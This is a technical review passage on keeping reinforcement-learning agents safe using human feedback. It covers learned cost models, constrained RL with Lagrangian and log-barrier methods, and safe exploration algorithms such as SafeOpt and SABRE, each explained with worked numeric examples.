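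A filter can also be too cautious because the world model loses information when it compresses each observation into a short internal code. If the model keeps the position of a cup but not whether it is full, a filter that prevents spills has to stop the robot from tilting empty cups too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of adding safety labels to such a system. Training a separate network on the safety labels alone and placing it beside the world model produced the filter that refused the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals.

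Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal every error, because they can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks kept agreeing, and the car crashed under the existing filters, including the one by Seo and colleagues. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what happens. As the errors grow, it checks a wider range of possible outcomes and rates the action by the worst of them. In the slippery area, it took over early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. This works only if the model makes a noticeable error while there is still time to react, as it does when a car starts to slide but not when a porcelain cup slips out of a robot's grip.

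## How do human comparisons become a limit on what the agent may do?

Blockers and safety filters check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over a whole journey. When a car keeps following others too closely, for example, no single action is bad enough to block. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) covers this kind of harm because it limits the average total cost. If nobody can write down the cost of each action, a cost model can learn it from people's judgements, and the agent can train against that model.

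Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use self-driving to explain why the cost needs its own model. The time a car takes to reach its destination is an adequate reward and easy to write down. The cost is harder to specify because it would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the position of every nearby car and pedestrian, so human judgement is most useful for learning the cost.

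A designer could instead train one model on people's overall preferences and add its output to the task reward, but would then have to choose its weight. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried weights from 0.1 to 1.0 in simulated control tasks. Depending on the weight, the agents often either did the task well and caused a lot of harm, or stayed safe and did the task badly. With a separate cost model and a limit, the training algorithm adjusts the weight itself.

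A separate cost model can also work for more than one robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from feedback on a very simple simulated robot, leaving out readings about the robot's own body. They then used those costs to train a four-legged robot to reach targets without hitting obstacles, without collecting new feedback. The four-legged robot's average cost was 37, within the limit of 40, compared with 41 for one trained on the true costs.

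### The training loop

Training usually repeats four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. People compare some of the trajectories or label them safe or unsafe.
3. The cost model trains on the answers.
4. The agent updates its policy to earn more reward while keeping the predicted cost under the limit.

The loop has to repeat because each new policy takes the agent into situations that nobody has judged yet.

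The fourth step usually relies on the Lagrangian method, which gives each policy a single score:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

Here d is the limit and λ is the price of harm. After each round, the algorithm changes the price according to how far the cost was from the limit:

new λ = λ + η × (expected cost − d), but never below 0

The constant η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 20, η is 0.01, and a delivery robot can take a fast route (reward 14, cost 30) or a slow one (reward 10, cost 15). λ starts at 0, so the robot takes the fast route. Its cost is 10 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 per round. After three rounds λ is 0.3. The fast route now scores 14 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 and the slow one scores 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5, so the robot switches. The slow route's cost is 5 under the limit, so λ drops to 0.25 and the fast route scores higher again. From then on the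 robot takes the fast route in one round out of three, and its average cost equals the limit of 20.

Real policies can change gradually instead of jumping between two routes, so they tend to settle near the limit. But λ rises only after the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

### From labelled segments to costs

Chirra and colleagues call their version of this loop Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It collects feedback between rounds of training, so the agent never waits for an answer while acting. The person watches a whole trajectory and then labels each segment. A segment counts as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. This fixed rule should produce more consistent labels than a general impression would. The cost of each step is either 0 or 1, and the designer sets the limit in advance.

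A segment's label doesn't show which steps were unsafe, so RLSF copies the label onto every step in the segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. Predicting how likely each step is to be safe and multiplying the predictions would make training unstable, because the product becomes very small over long segments (about 0.00004 for 1,000 steps at 99% each).

Many of the copied labels are wrong, but only in one direction. A harmful step never appears in a segment labelled safe, while a harmless step can appear in both kinds. With enough data, the classifier's estimate approaches a simple ratio:

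P(step is safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

If a harmless stretch of road appears 70 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.7 and the step gets a cost of 0. If the stretch leads up to a dangerous junction, it might appear 20 times in safe segments and 80 times in unsafe ones. The estimate is then 0.2, and the step wrongly gets a cost of 1.

The learned cost is therefore never too low, provided that every label is correct and the feedback covers every step the agent might take. Under those conditions, a policy that meets the limit with the learned cost also meets it with the true cost. But the learned cost can be too high, which may make the agent too cautious. A slightly higher limit improved its performance in one task, but the guarantee then holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

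To save human time, RLSF requests feedback only on trajectories that contain something new. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and counts which codes have already appeared in the feedback. RLSF shows a person a trajectory if enough of its states have unseen codes, so the requests become rarer as the agent stops finding new states. In a comparison of selection rules, this one selected roughly 1,950 trajectories and led to better results than selecting at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000. At 30 seconds per trajectory, a person would still need about 16 hours to review them.

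In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. In one, where a simulated two-legged walker has to obey a speed limit, RLSF earned 2,783 points, compared with 2,947 for the agent with the true cost, and broke the limit on 0.05% of steps. One label per episode was enough for this task.

The hardest tasks needed a label for every step because the robots touched small obstacles only for a moment. The driving tasks also needed step-by-step labels because the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier with no safe examples. All the labels came from a script, and the researchers acknowledge that real people would make mistakes.

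RLSF also needs someone to state the limit as a number. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume nobody can, and learn from a single safe or unsafe label for each trajectory. Their model estimates the probability that the trajectory is still safe after each step. If the estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.45, that step halved the chance and gets a score of 0.5, while a harmless step gets 1. The agent must then keep at least 90% of its trajectories safe, instead of keeping an average cost under a limit. In simulated control tasks, it performed close to an agent with full knowledge of the constraint. But the 90% rule counts a trajectory that barely exceeds the limit the same as a disaster.

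### When the ranking is right but the average is wrong

A limit on average cost does take the size of a disaster into account, but only if the cost model gets that size right. Li and colleagues found that costs learned with the Bradley-Terry model tend to hide rare, very large harms. Suppose the limit is 20 and a policy produces ten trajectories. Nine of them cost 10 and one costs 150:

true average = (9 × 10 + 150) / 10 = 24

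This policy breaks the limit. Now suppose a cost model gets the nine ordinary trajectories right but gives the worst one a cost of only 60:

predicted average = (9 × 10 + 60) / 10 = 15

The model ranks all ten correctly and puts each of them on the right side of the limit, so it is consistent with every comparison and safety label. Yet it makes the policy appear to be well within the limit. The Lagrangian method would then lower the penalty and allow the agent to take more risk.

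Costs like this are common in control tasks because one accident often leads to another. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be near other hazards, so its cost keeps growing. Comparisons reveal little about this growth. Once the estimated costs of two trajectories differ by 5, the Bradley-Terry model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%, and widening the gap to 14 hardly reduces the loss.

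Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone" above the limit. Their cost model already puts the limit at 0, and an unsafe trajectory now has to score well above 0 before the model fits its label:

P(τ is unsafe) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Ĉ(τ) − δ))]

The dead zone has width δ. For an unsafe trajectory with an estimated cost of 1, the ordinary formula gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. With δ = 1, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the estimate up almost twice as hard. The researchers prove that, after the same amount of training, every unsafe trajectory has a higher estimated cost with the dead zone than with the ordinary loss.

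The dead zone can't recover the true figure of 150, because none of the labels contain it. It raises the costs of unsafe trajectories in general, by an amount that someone has to choose. In tests, a width of 0.1 was too small to help much, and a width of 2 made the agent too cautious.

Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL) therefore adjusts δ during training. The cost model first trains on existing comparisons and labels. While the policy is learning, people label small batches of new trajectories, and the algorithm compares the share they call unsafe with the share the model predicts. If people call 30% unsafe and the model predicts 10%, the algorithm raises δ. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the final cost was 18.5 with new labels during training and 22.7 without them.

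This check compares how often harm happens, not how bad it is. In the example with ten trajectories, people and the model would both label one in ten unsafe, so the check would show no error even though the predicted average is 9 too low.

The researchers tested PbCRL in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average cost in three navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets:

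| Task | Limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The plain Bradley-Terry model led to costs 20% to 35% over the limit. It did better in tasks where the robot only had to obey a speed limit. In one of these, it kept costs within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL, perhaps because speeding is less likely than a collision to lead to further harm.

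RLSF was safe but earned little reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLSF overestimating costs when it learns them from segments. In its designers' tests on similar tasks, where every step was labeled, RLSF earned far more, so its low reward in Li and colleagues' comparison may be due as much to less detailed feedback as to the algorithm.

A simpler remedy is to give the plain model a stricter limit. This lowered the true cost, but the trade-off between safety and reward was worse than with PbCRL. It also requires a designer to know how wrong the model is, which is hard when the true limit exists only in people's answers.

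### Asking how much worse

People could supply the missing information themselves. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. A car that brushes a branch and a car that hits a pedestrian both rank below a clean drive, but the gap is far larger for the car that hits the pedestrian.

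The answer enters the Bradley-Terry formula as a margin m:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B − m))]

If A's score is higher by 2 and there is no margin, the probability that the person prefers A is 88%. With a margin of 2, that probability falls to 50%, and the gap must be 4 for it to reach 88% again. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change, such as a larger penalty for entering a certain area. It keeps changes that fit the rankings better and occasionally keeps one that fits worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

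In one test, entering an orange area had a true penalty of 10 and entering a red one had a penalty of 100. The person said that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, which brought the estimates much closer to the true penalties. In another test, a simulated runner was not allowed past a certain line. The method's estimate of the line was typically off by about 0.3 units, compared with more than 8 for an earlier method, and it took 55 minutes instead of nearly six hours. However, it learned from 100 bad demonstrations, while the earlier method had none labelled as bad. The method also assumes that the task reward is known.

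### Mistakes and early warnings

Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, although people may not agree on where the limit lies.

People also tend to react to danger before it arrives, so an algorithm that takes their signals literally may blame the approach to a hazard rather than the hazard itself. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the person is reacting to the harm they expect:

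P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected discounted future cost)

The constant α and the discount factor γ describe how cautious the person is. Suppose α is 1 and the robot will hit a hazard ten steps from now, at a cost of 1. A person with γ = 0.98 has a 56% chance of stopping it now, and a person with γ = 0.7 has a 3% chance. An algorithm that knows how cautious the person is can infer the hazards from the stops.

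The researchers asked 100 volunteers when they would stop a simulated robot in nine videos. In three of the four videos they plotted, at least one setting of γ gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the best setting could differ between videos. An algorithm that assumed the wrong level of caution would misplace the hazards or misjudge how severe they are.

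### Learning the limit from recordings

An agent that learns entirely from existing recordings causes no new harm while it trains. But errors in a learned reward and a learned cost can build up over a long task, and the agent can't find them by testing its policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore trains the policy directly on human feedback, without a reward or cost model.

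PreSa uses comparisons of how well the agent did the task and separate safety labels. It scores each recorded segment by how much more likely the segment's actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy, and predicts that a segment is safe if it scores above average. A segment that scores 2 above average has an 88% predicted chance of being safe, so the probability of the correct label is 88% if people labelled it safe and 12% if they labelled it unsafe. The constraint requires the average probability of the correct label to reach a threshold, and a Lagrangian penalty enforces this while the policy learns from the comparisons.

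In a simulated drone task, tightening the threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where 1 is the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. PreSa stayed under the limit in 14 of the 17 tasks reported in detail. A two-stage method adapted from Safe RLHF, a technique for language models, usually earned more reward, but its average cost was above the limit in all three groups of tasks.

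Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with real people, who gave the feedback for two simulated driving tasks and then judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63% for the two-stage method and 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences. This suggests that separate safety labels helped, although participants still judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives unsafe.

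Sometimes an agent already does its task well and only needs to become safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes such an agent's policy on just 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. At each recorded state, the algorithm samples an action from the current policy and compares it with the recorded one. It favours the recorded action if the trajectory was safe and the sampled action if it was unsafe. Many of these comparisons are misleading, because the sampled action may be no worse than the one in a safe trajectory, or no better than the one in an unsafe trajectory. The algorithm therefore also trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories. Without this step, the policy soon lost its ability to do the task.

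Fine-tuning took about an hour and a half and reduced costs by at least 60% in most tasks. All twelve policies started above the limit, and eleven ended up under it. The policies varied a lot in how much of their original performance they kept, although Verma and colleagues describe it as retained. A simulated four-legged robot kept all of its reward while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, again with a limit of 1. In a task where a ball has to move fast, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

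### Crowds with different goals

Preference data often come from many people who want different things. Lin and Brown assume that these people still agree about what is dangerous. One person may want a robot to go left and another right, but neither wants it to hit a wall. Lin and Brown aim to extract what people agree on and use it in a new task whose reward does not account for safety.

A single model trained on everyone's answers learns to prefer safe trajectories, but it also learns the majority's goals. In one test, the majority wanted the robot to stand still and contributed ten times as much data as the others. Adding that model to the reward for a new task would discourage the robot from moving, even when moving is harmless and necessary.

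Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their algorithm infers groups of similar preferences from the answers and learns a small policy, called a skill, for each kind of goal. A second policy learns which skill to use at each moment and is trained only on the reward for the new task. Every skill avoids what the whole crowd avoids, so switching between them should be safe too. If the agent keeps learning by acting, it explores by trying different skills rather than arbitrary movements.

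The researchers scaled the average cost across six simulated tasks so that ignoring safety scored 1.00. With skills, the cost fell to 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the version, and the agents earned 92% to 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding the crowd's reward model to the task reward with equal weights lowered the cost to 0.05, but the agents earned only 82% of that reward. Performance also declined much less with skills when one group supplied most of the data.

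The researchers used a program to simulate the crowd, whose members never disagreed about safety. The proof behind the method requires each member to prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, however well the unsafe one serves their goal. If some people would accept a scratched bumper to arrive earlier, they no longer share one safety rule, and the guarantee doesn't apply. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, the agents still did their tasks well but became less safe.

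### Harm on the way to a safe policy

The Lagrangian method is designed to produce a policy that is safe at the end of training. In the Goal task, where the cost limit is 20, one version of PbCRL had an average cost of 24.8 midway through training and 18.4 at the end. The full version adds a term that pushes the cost model's estimates further apart, which gives the agent a clearer signal about what to avoid. This lowered the midway cost to 18.4. The agent therefore became safe sooner in this task, but the method does not guarantee that the cost stays under the limit from the start.

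Feedback on recorded trajectories also comes too late to prevent the first accident of a new kind. The cost model has no examples of the danger, so it may predict a low cost, and RLSF's novelty rule sends the trajectory to a person only after any collision has happened. To keep every policy under the limit during training, an algorithm has to allow for errors in the cost model before it tries a new policy.

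## Can the agent be kept safe at every step of training, and at what price?

An agent can account for what it doesn't know by starting with behaviour that people know is safe and trying something new only when the evidence implies that it is safe too. This works only if danger changes gradually with behaviour. If a robot walks safely at 1 metre per second, it can probably do so at 1.05, and once it has tried 1.05 it has evidence about 1.1. If danger could appear suddenly, success at one speed would be no evidence about the next.

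### Growing a safe region

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, made this idea precise in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses from a list of settings, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord. Each setting has an unknown score, and a score below a threshold h is unsafe. Someone has to supply at least one setting that they know is safe. SafeOpt then certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x meets this condition:

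lowest plausible score of x − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The constant L is the fastest rate at which the score can change between settings. Suppose h is 3, L is 2, and a tested setting has a score of 5, give or take 1. Its lowest plausible score is 4, so every setting within a distance of (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5 is safe. If more measurements of that setting narrow the uncertainty to 0.2, its lowest plausible score rises to 4.8 and the safe distance to 0.9, so the agent can safely try settings farther away.

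The plausible range comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every setting's score from the measurements so far and estimates how far off each prediction may be. SafeOpt tries only certified settings. It picks the one with the most uncertain score among those that might be best or might enlarge the safe region. If its assumptions hold, then with high probability it never tries an unsafe setting and finds a setting close to the best it can reach.

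If an unsafe region surrounds the best setting overall, SafeOpt will never reach that setting. The guarantee also depends on L being large enough. If the score in the example could actually change at a rate of 4, a setting 0.9 away could score as low as 4.8 − 4 × 0.9 = 1.2, far below the threshold.

One test used movie ratings and counted any rating below the overall average as unsafe. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while a standard algorithm's fourth suggestion was unsafe. Across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe suggestions. It also did well on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries.

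A patient's comfort and a treatment's usefulness are hard to measure on one scale, so *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) models them separately. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe region and then looks for the most useful setting inside it. In the second stage, it can learn from preferences between the current setting and the previous one, so nobody has to give a treatment a numerical score.

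StageOpt chose stimulation patterns for a 32-electrode implant to try to improve the grip of one tetraplegic patient (paralyzed in all four limbs). Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 rounds, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had found.

This is encouraging, but if each trial carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of 564 safe trials in a row would still be about 57%. StageOpt also assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same, but the therapy is meant to change that response, so a pattern that was comfortable in the first week might not be in the tenth.

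### Letting people tune a machine

Some researchers accept an occasional bad trial in exchange for faster learning. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) studied how people like to walk in a powered exoskeleton, a robotic frame that moves the wearer's legs. Four features, including step length and step duration, gave 1,750 possible gaits. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits and rated them "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that the wearer felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. The participants could also say whether they preferred the current gait to the previous one.

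ROIAL tries a gait if this condition holds:

predicted score + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

A positive λ lets the algorithm try unfamiliar gaits that might be acceptable, while a negative λ makes it avoid them. The algorithm multiplies λ by the uncertainty in a gait's predicted score and adds the result to that score. Suppose the score is 0.2 below the threshold, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 0.45, which the researchers used for the exoskeleton, the total is 0.025 above the threshold, so the wearer tries the gait. With λ = −0.45, the total is 0.425 below, so the algorithm avoids it. In simulation, the negative setting led to fewer very bad choices, and the algorithm still predicted preferences about as well as it did with no restriction.

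The 30 gaits that each person tried during training were less than 2% of the possible gaits, yet most of the algorithm's predictions for ten other gaits were within one category of the wearer's rating. All three people disliked gaits with the least pelvic movement, but they disagreed about step length and duration. This is a reason to learn safety limits separately for each person, at least when safety includes how the wearer feels. However, the ratings were inconsistent, and the researchers say they would have to repeat the study with people who are paralysed before drawing firm conclusions about them.

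*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used a similar rule to tune the safety controller of a four-legged robot. The controller relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. h could be, for instance, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum gap. The controller changes any command that would make h fall too fast for its current value. It might let the robot approach at 2 metres per second when h is 2 metres, but at only 0.5 metres per second when h is 0.5 metres. The robot has to slow down as it gets closer, and in theory it never crosses the boundary.

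In practice, the controller also has to allow for errors in the robot's camera and for disturbances such as a slippery floor. If engineers assume the worst about both, the robot becomes extremely cautious. Cosner and colleagues instead let a person watch the robot with different settings, say which behaviour they prefer, and label each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm then mostly avoids settings it predicts the person would label unsafe. They tested the robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors. The robot was a Unitree A1, according to *POLAR* (2022), which describes the software used in these experiments.

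Cosner and colleagues call their method "safety-aware" because it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid unsafe settings. It picks the first few settings at random, before anyone has labelled any. They consider this acceptable because the controller already provides some protection, so a setting that a person labels unsafe is undesirable rather than catastrophic.

These four algorithms choose one setting per trial. Trying one gait doesn't change which gaits are available next, so a bad choice usually affects only that trial. An agent learning a longer task makes a sequence of choices, and each choice changes the situation it faces next.

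### Acting only where every possible rule agrees

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proved that an agent can learn sequences of actions from safety labels without ever taking an unsafe action. A person labels an action in a given state as safe or unsafe only between episodes, so the agent never has to wait for a label while it acts.

The SABRE algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules about what is safe and discards each rule that contradicts a label. The agent may take an action only if every remaining rule allows it. Suppose a cleaning robot has to learn how close to a staircase it can safely roll forward. Each candidate rule is a minimum distance. If the robot's owner has said rolling forward is safe from 50 cm and unsafe from 10 cm, the true minimum could be anywhere in between, so the robot may roll forward only from 50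 cm or more.

If one roll takes the robot to 40 cm, it stops there, because standing still is always safe. After the episode, the owner labels whether rolling forward from 40 cm is safe. If it is, the robot can go a little further next time. The robot learns about a risky action by reaching a place where the action is possible, without having to take it.

An agent that only did its task and asked about whatever it came across might take a long time to settle the uncertain cases. SABRE therefore gives the agent an exploration bonus for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, but the agent can earn it only through actions already certified. At the end, the agent learns the task using certified actions.

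Some uncertain states may remain, and avoiding them can reduce the agent's reward. Bennett and colleagues show that this loss is at most the length of an episode times the highest chance that any safe policy would reach an uncertain state. With 100 steps per episode, a reward of at most 1 per step and a 0.1% chance, the agent loses at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per episode. The numbers of episodes and labels needed are also polynomially bounded, with fewer labels than episodes.

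The safety guarantee is a certainty, because a correct label can never eliminate the true rule. If every remaining rule allows an action, the true rule does too. But this argument requires that:

- every label is correct
- the true rule is among the candidates
- the agent starts with a policy that is always safe, such as standing still
- a reinforcement learning algorithm exists that can solve the task while following only permitted policies.

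One wrong answer can break the guarantee. Suppose the true minimum distance is 25 cm, but the owner says that rolling forward from 20 cm is safe. SABRE discards every rule with a minimum above 20 cm, including the true one, and the robot may then roll down the stairs. Gu and colleagues point out that research on safe robot learning often neglects the possibility that people give wrong safety signals.

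Yes-or-no labels also give the agent less information than numbers would. If the owner could say that 50 cm was "very safe" and 40 cm "a little less safe", the robot could estimate the limit. If both distances are only labelled "safe", it can't tell whether it has 5 cm or 30 cm left before the limit.

### A barrier that grows near the limit

Chen and colleagues allow people's answers to be noisy, but limit average harm instead of forbidding individual actions. They require every policy the agent runs during training to stay within this limit, including those it runs only to find out how to improve. A Lagrangian method doesn't meet this requirement, because it may raise the penalty only after the agent has broken the limit.

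Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), maximises this objective:

expected reward + η × Σ log(constraint margin)

The sum runs over all the safety limits. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which creates a barrier just inside each limit. The constant η sets the barrier's strength. Near a limit, using up a little more of the margin raises the agent's penalty by η / margin per unit.

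Suppose η is 0.05 and the agent gains one unit of reward for each unit of margin it uses up. At a margin of 0.5, the barrier's penalty is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 per unit, which is less than the reward, so the agent keeps going. At a margin of 0.05, the penalty equals the reward and the agent stops. At 0.01, the penalty is 5, so the agent moves back. The agent therefore forgoes the reward it could have earned by going right up to the limit.

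The agent doesn't know its margins or how a change in its policy would affect them. Each round of training therefore has three steps:

1. **Estimate the margins.** The agent runs its current policy many times, and several people judge whether each result is harmless.
2. **Find a direction.** The agent makes small random changes to its policy, and people compare the results with those of the unchanged policy.
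3. **Take a limited step.** The algorithm works out how far the policy can move without using up more than half of any margin.

In the first step, the algorithm converts the share of people who answered "harmless" into a distance from the limit and subtracts an allowance for error, which makes the barrier stronger than it needs to be. If the true margin is 0.05, an estimate of 0.1 would halve the push away from the limit, which could lead to harm. An estimate of 0.04 would raise the push by a quarter, which only wastes some reward.

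In the second step, people say which of two results is more helpful and which is more harmless. If 55% find the changed policy's result more helpful, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. The algorithm uses hundreds of such comparisons, each with a different random change, to estimate which direction improves helpfulness and how fast each margin would shrink. It is called "zeroth-order" because it estimates these slopes from differences in results instead of calculating them directly. It trains no reward or cost model, so the agent has no such model's mistakes to exploit.

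Earlier methods of this kind used one random direction for all the comparisons in a round. That works on average over many rounds, but any single estimate can be far off, and one bad step can break a limit. Chen and colleagues give each comparison its own direction. They also run both policies with the same random numbers, so the results differ only if the policies choose different actions. This is possible with a language model or a simulator, where a programmer can set the random numbers, but not in real traffic.

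### Why half a margin at a time?

In the third step, the algorithm limits how far the policy's parameters may move:

distance ≤ α / (√(Mα) + 2β)

Here α is the cautious estimate of the margin, β is the fastest rate at which the margin could be changing in the chosen direction, and M limits how quickly that rate can change. Moving a distance u reduces the margin by at most βu + Mu²/2.

Suppose the margin α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and M is 0.5. The policy can then move 0.2 / (0.32 + 0.6) ≈ 0.22. This uses up at most 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.22² ≈ 0.08, less than half of the margin. If the margin were 0.02, the policy could move only 0.03. A second condition, which ensures that the barrier objective doesn't get worse, can shorten the step further.

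Repeated halving never takes a margin to zero, but ten halvings would reduce 0.2 to 0.0002, which is too small to measure with any realistic number of human answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also prove that every margin stays above a fixed minimum. Once a margin is small enough, the barrier outweighs everything else in the objective. The next step then can't reduce the product of the nearly exhausted margins, so one can shrink only if another grows. The random changes in the second step use at most half of the minimum margin, so the experimental policies stay feasible too.

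This part of the proof assumes that, near the limits, some change to the policy always increases all the nearly exhausted margins at once. The assumption might fail for a hospital robot if moving away from a patient always took it closer to a nurse. The guaranteed minimum margin can also be tiny. With η = 0.05, it is at most about 0.004 with one limit and 0.0000005 with three. The margins in the experiments stayed much larger, though.

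### How much reward does the agent give up?

The first experiment used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three safety limits, in which more helpful actions tended to be more harmful. A policy that acts at random met the safety limits and earned 3.87, while the best policy that met them earned 5.31. Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method, a type of Lagrangian method, over 2,000 rounds of training and ten runs. Simulated judges gave all the answers.

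| | Judges per item | Rounds in which the policy broke a limit | Smallest margin of any policy run | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | +0.052 | 60% |
| Primal-dual | 64 | 66.6% | −0.192 | 94% |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | +0.048 | 35% |
| Primal-dual | 8 | 68.9% | −0.242 | 87% |

The versions with eight judges per item also ran a quarter as many trajectories per round. With less information, ZO-LBPG stayed safe but took smaller steps and learned less. The primal-dual method learned almost as much as before but broke the limits by a wider margin.

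In the second half of training, the primal-dual method's margin averaged close to zero, so it roughly met its theoretical guarantee of respecting the limits on average across rounds. This would be good enough for a team that trains in a simulator and uses only a feasible policy at the end, but not if people were exposed to the agent during training. The method broke a limit in at least 33% of rounds with every setting that Chen and colleagues tried, so the violations don't seem to come from one poor choice of settings.

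Better estimates recovered some of the lost reward. With twice as many comparisons per round, ZO-LBPG achieved 67% of the possible improvement instead of 60%. Without shared random numbers, it achieved 55% and still broke no limits. The latter result matters for robots because they can't replay the same conditions.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Two other models scored its responses for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers used these scores to simulate 256 judges per item. The average harmlessness had to be at least 2.25. Training lasted 300 rounds, with three runs of each main method:

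| | Final helpfulness | Rounds in which the policy broke the limit | Smallest estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.39 | | |
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | +0.03 |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| Helpfulness only (one run) | 3.52 | 91.7% | −1.03 |

Part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from policies that broke the limit. Its policies that stayed within the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, and compared with those, ZO-LBPG gave up about 0.12 in reward for safety rather than 0.20. ZO-LBPG's margin started at 0.89 and settled near 0.17, which is about the size of its allowance for error, so more precise estimates would let it move closer to the limit.

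The 0% figure is also less certain than it looks. The researchers' estimates of the margin had a standard error of about 0.05, so a policy with an estimated margin of 0.03 could have been slightly over the limit. They also checked the experimental policies only as a group in each round, because each policy produced just one response, which isn't enough to estimate its average harmlessness.

Training changed only eight numbers in the model. The researchers chose in advance what these numbers would control by comparing pairs of existing responses in which one was safer or more helpful than the other. An earlier choice, made without these comparisons, barely affected helpfulness or harmlessness. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can adjust a few well-chosen controls, which is much easier than training a whole network.

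### 157 million judgements

In each round of the language model experiment, 256 judges assessed 1,024 responses for harmlessness. They also compared 512 pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness:

1,024 × 256 + 512 × 256 × 2 = 524,288 judgements per round

Over 300 rounds, that makes about 157 million judgements for one training run. At three seconds each, the fastest typical pace of the contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, this would take about 131,000 hours, or 66 years of full-time work. Most people would need longer to read two responses of up to about 100 words. The contractors in those experiments needed at most five hours in total, although the agents had no safety guarantee.

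The artificial problem needed even more judgements, although it has only six states. With three limits and 64 judges per item, each round took 655,360 judgements, and 2,000 rounds took about 1.3 billion. The version with eight judges per item still took 41 million.

The number is so large because the algorithm needs an accurate estimate in every round and collects new answers each time. A reward model needs fewer because it can reuse old answers, but its predictions may be wrong for a policy that nobody has judged yet.

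Chen and colleagues also calculated how the number of judgements grows in theory. If ε is the error that the designer will accept in the final reward, and d is the number of parameters that training can change, the number of judgements grows roughly as:

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

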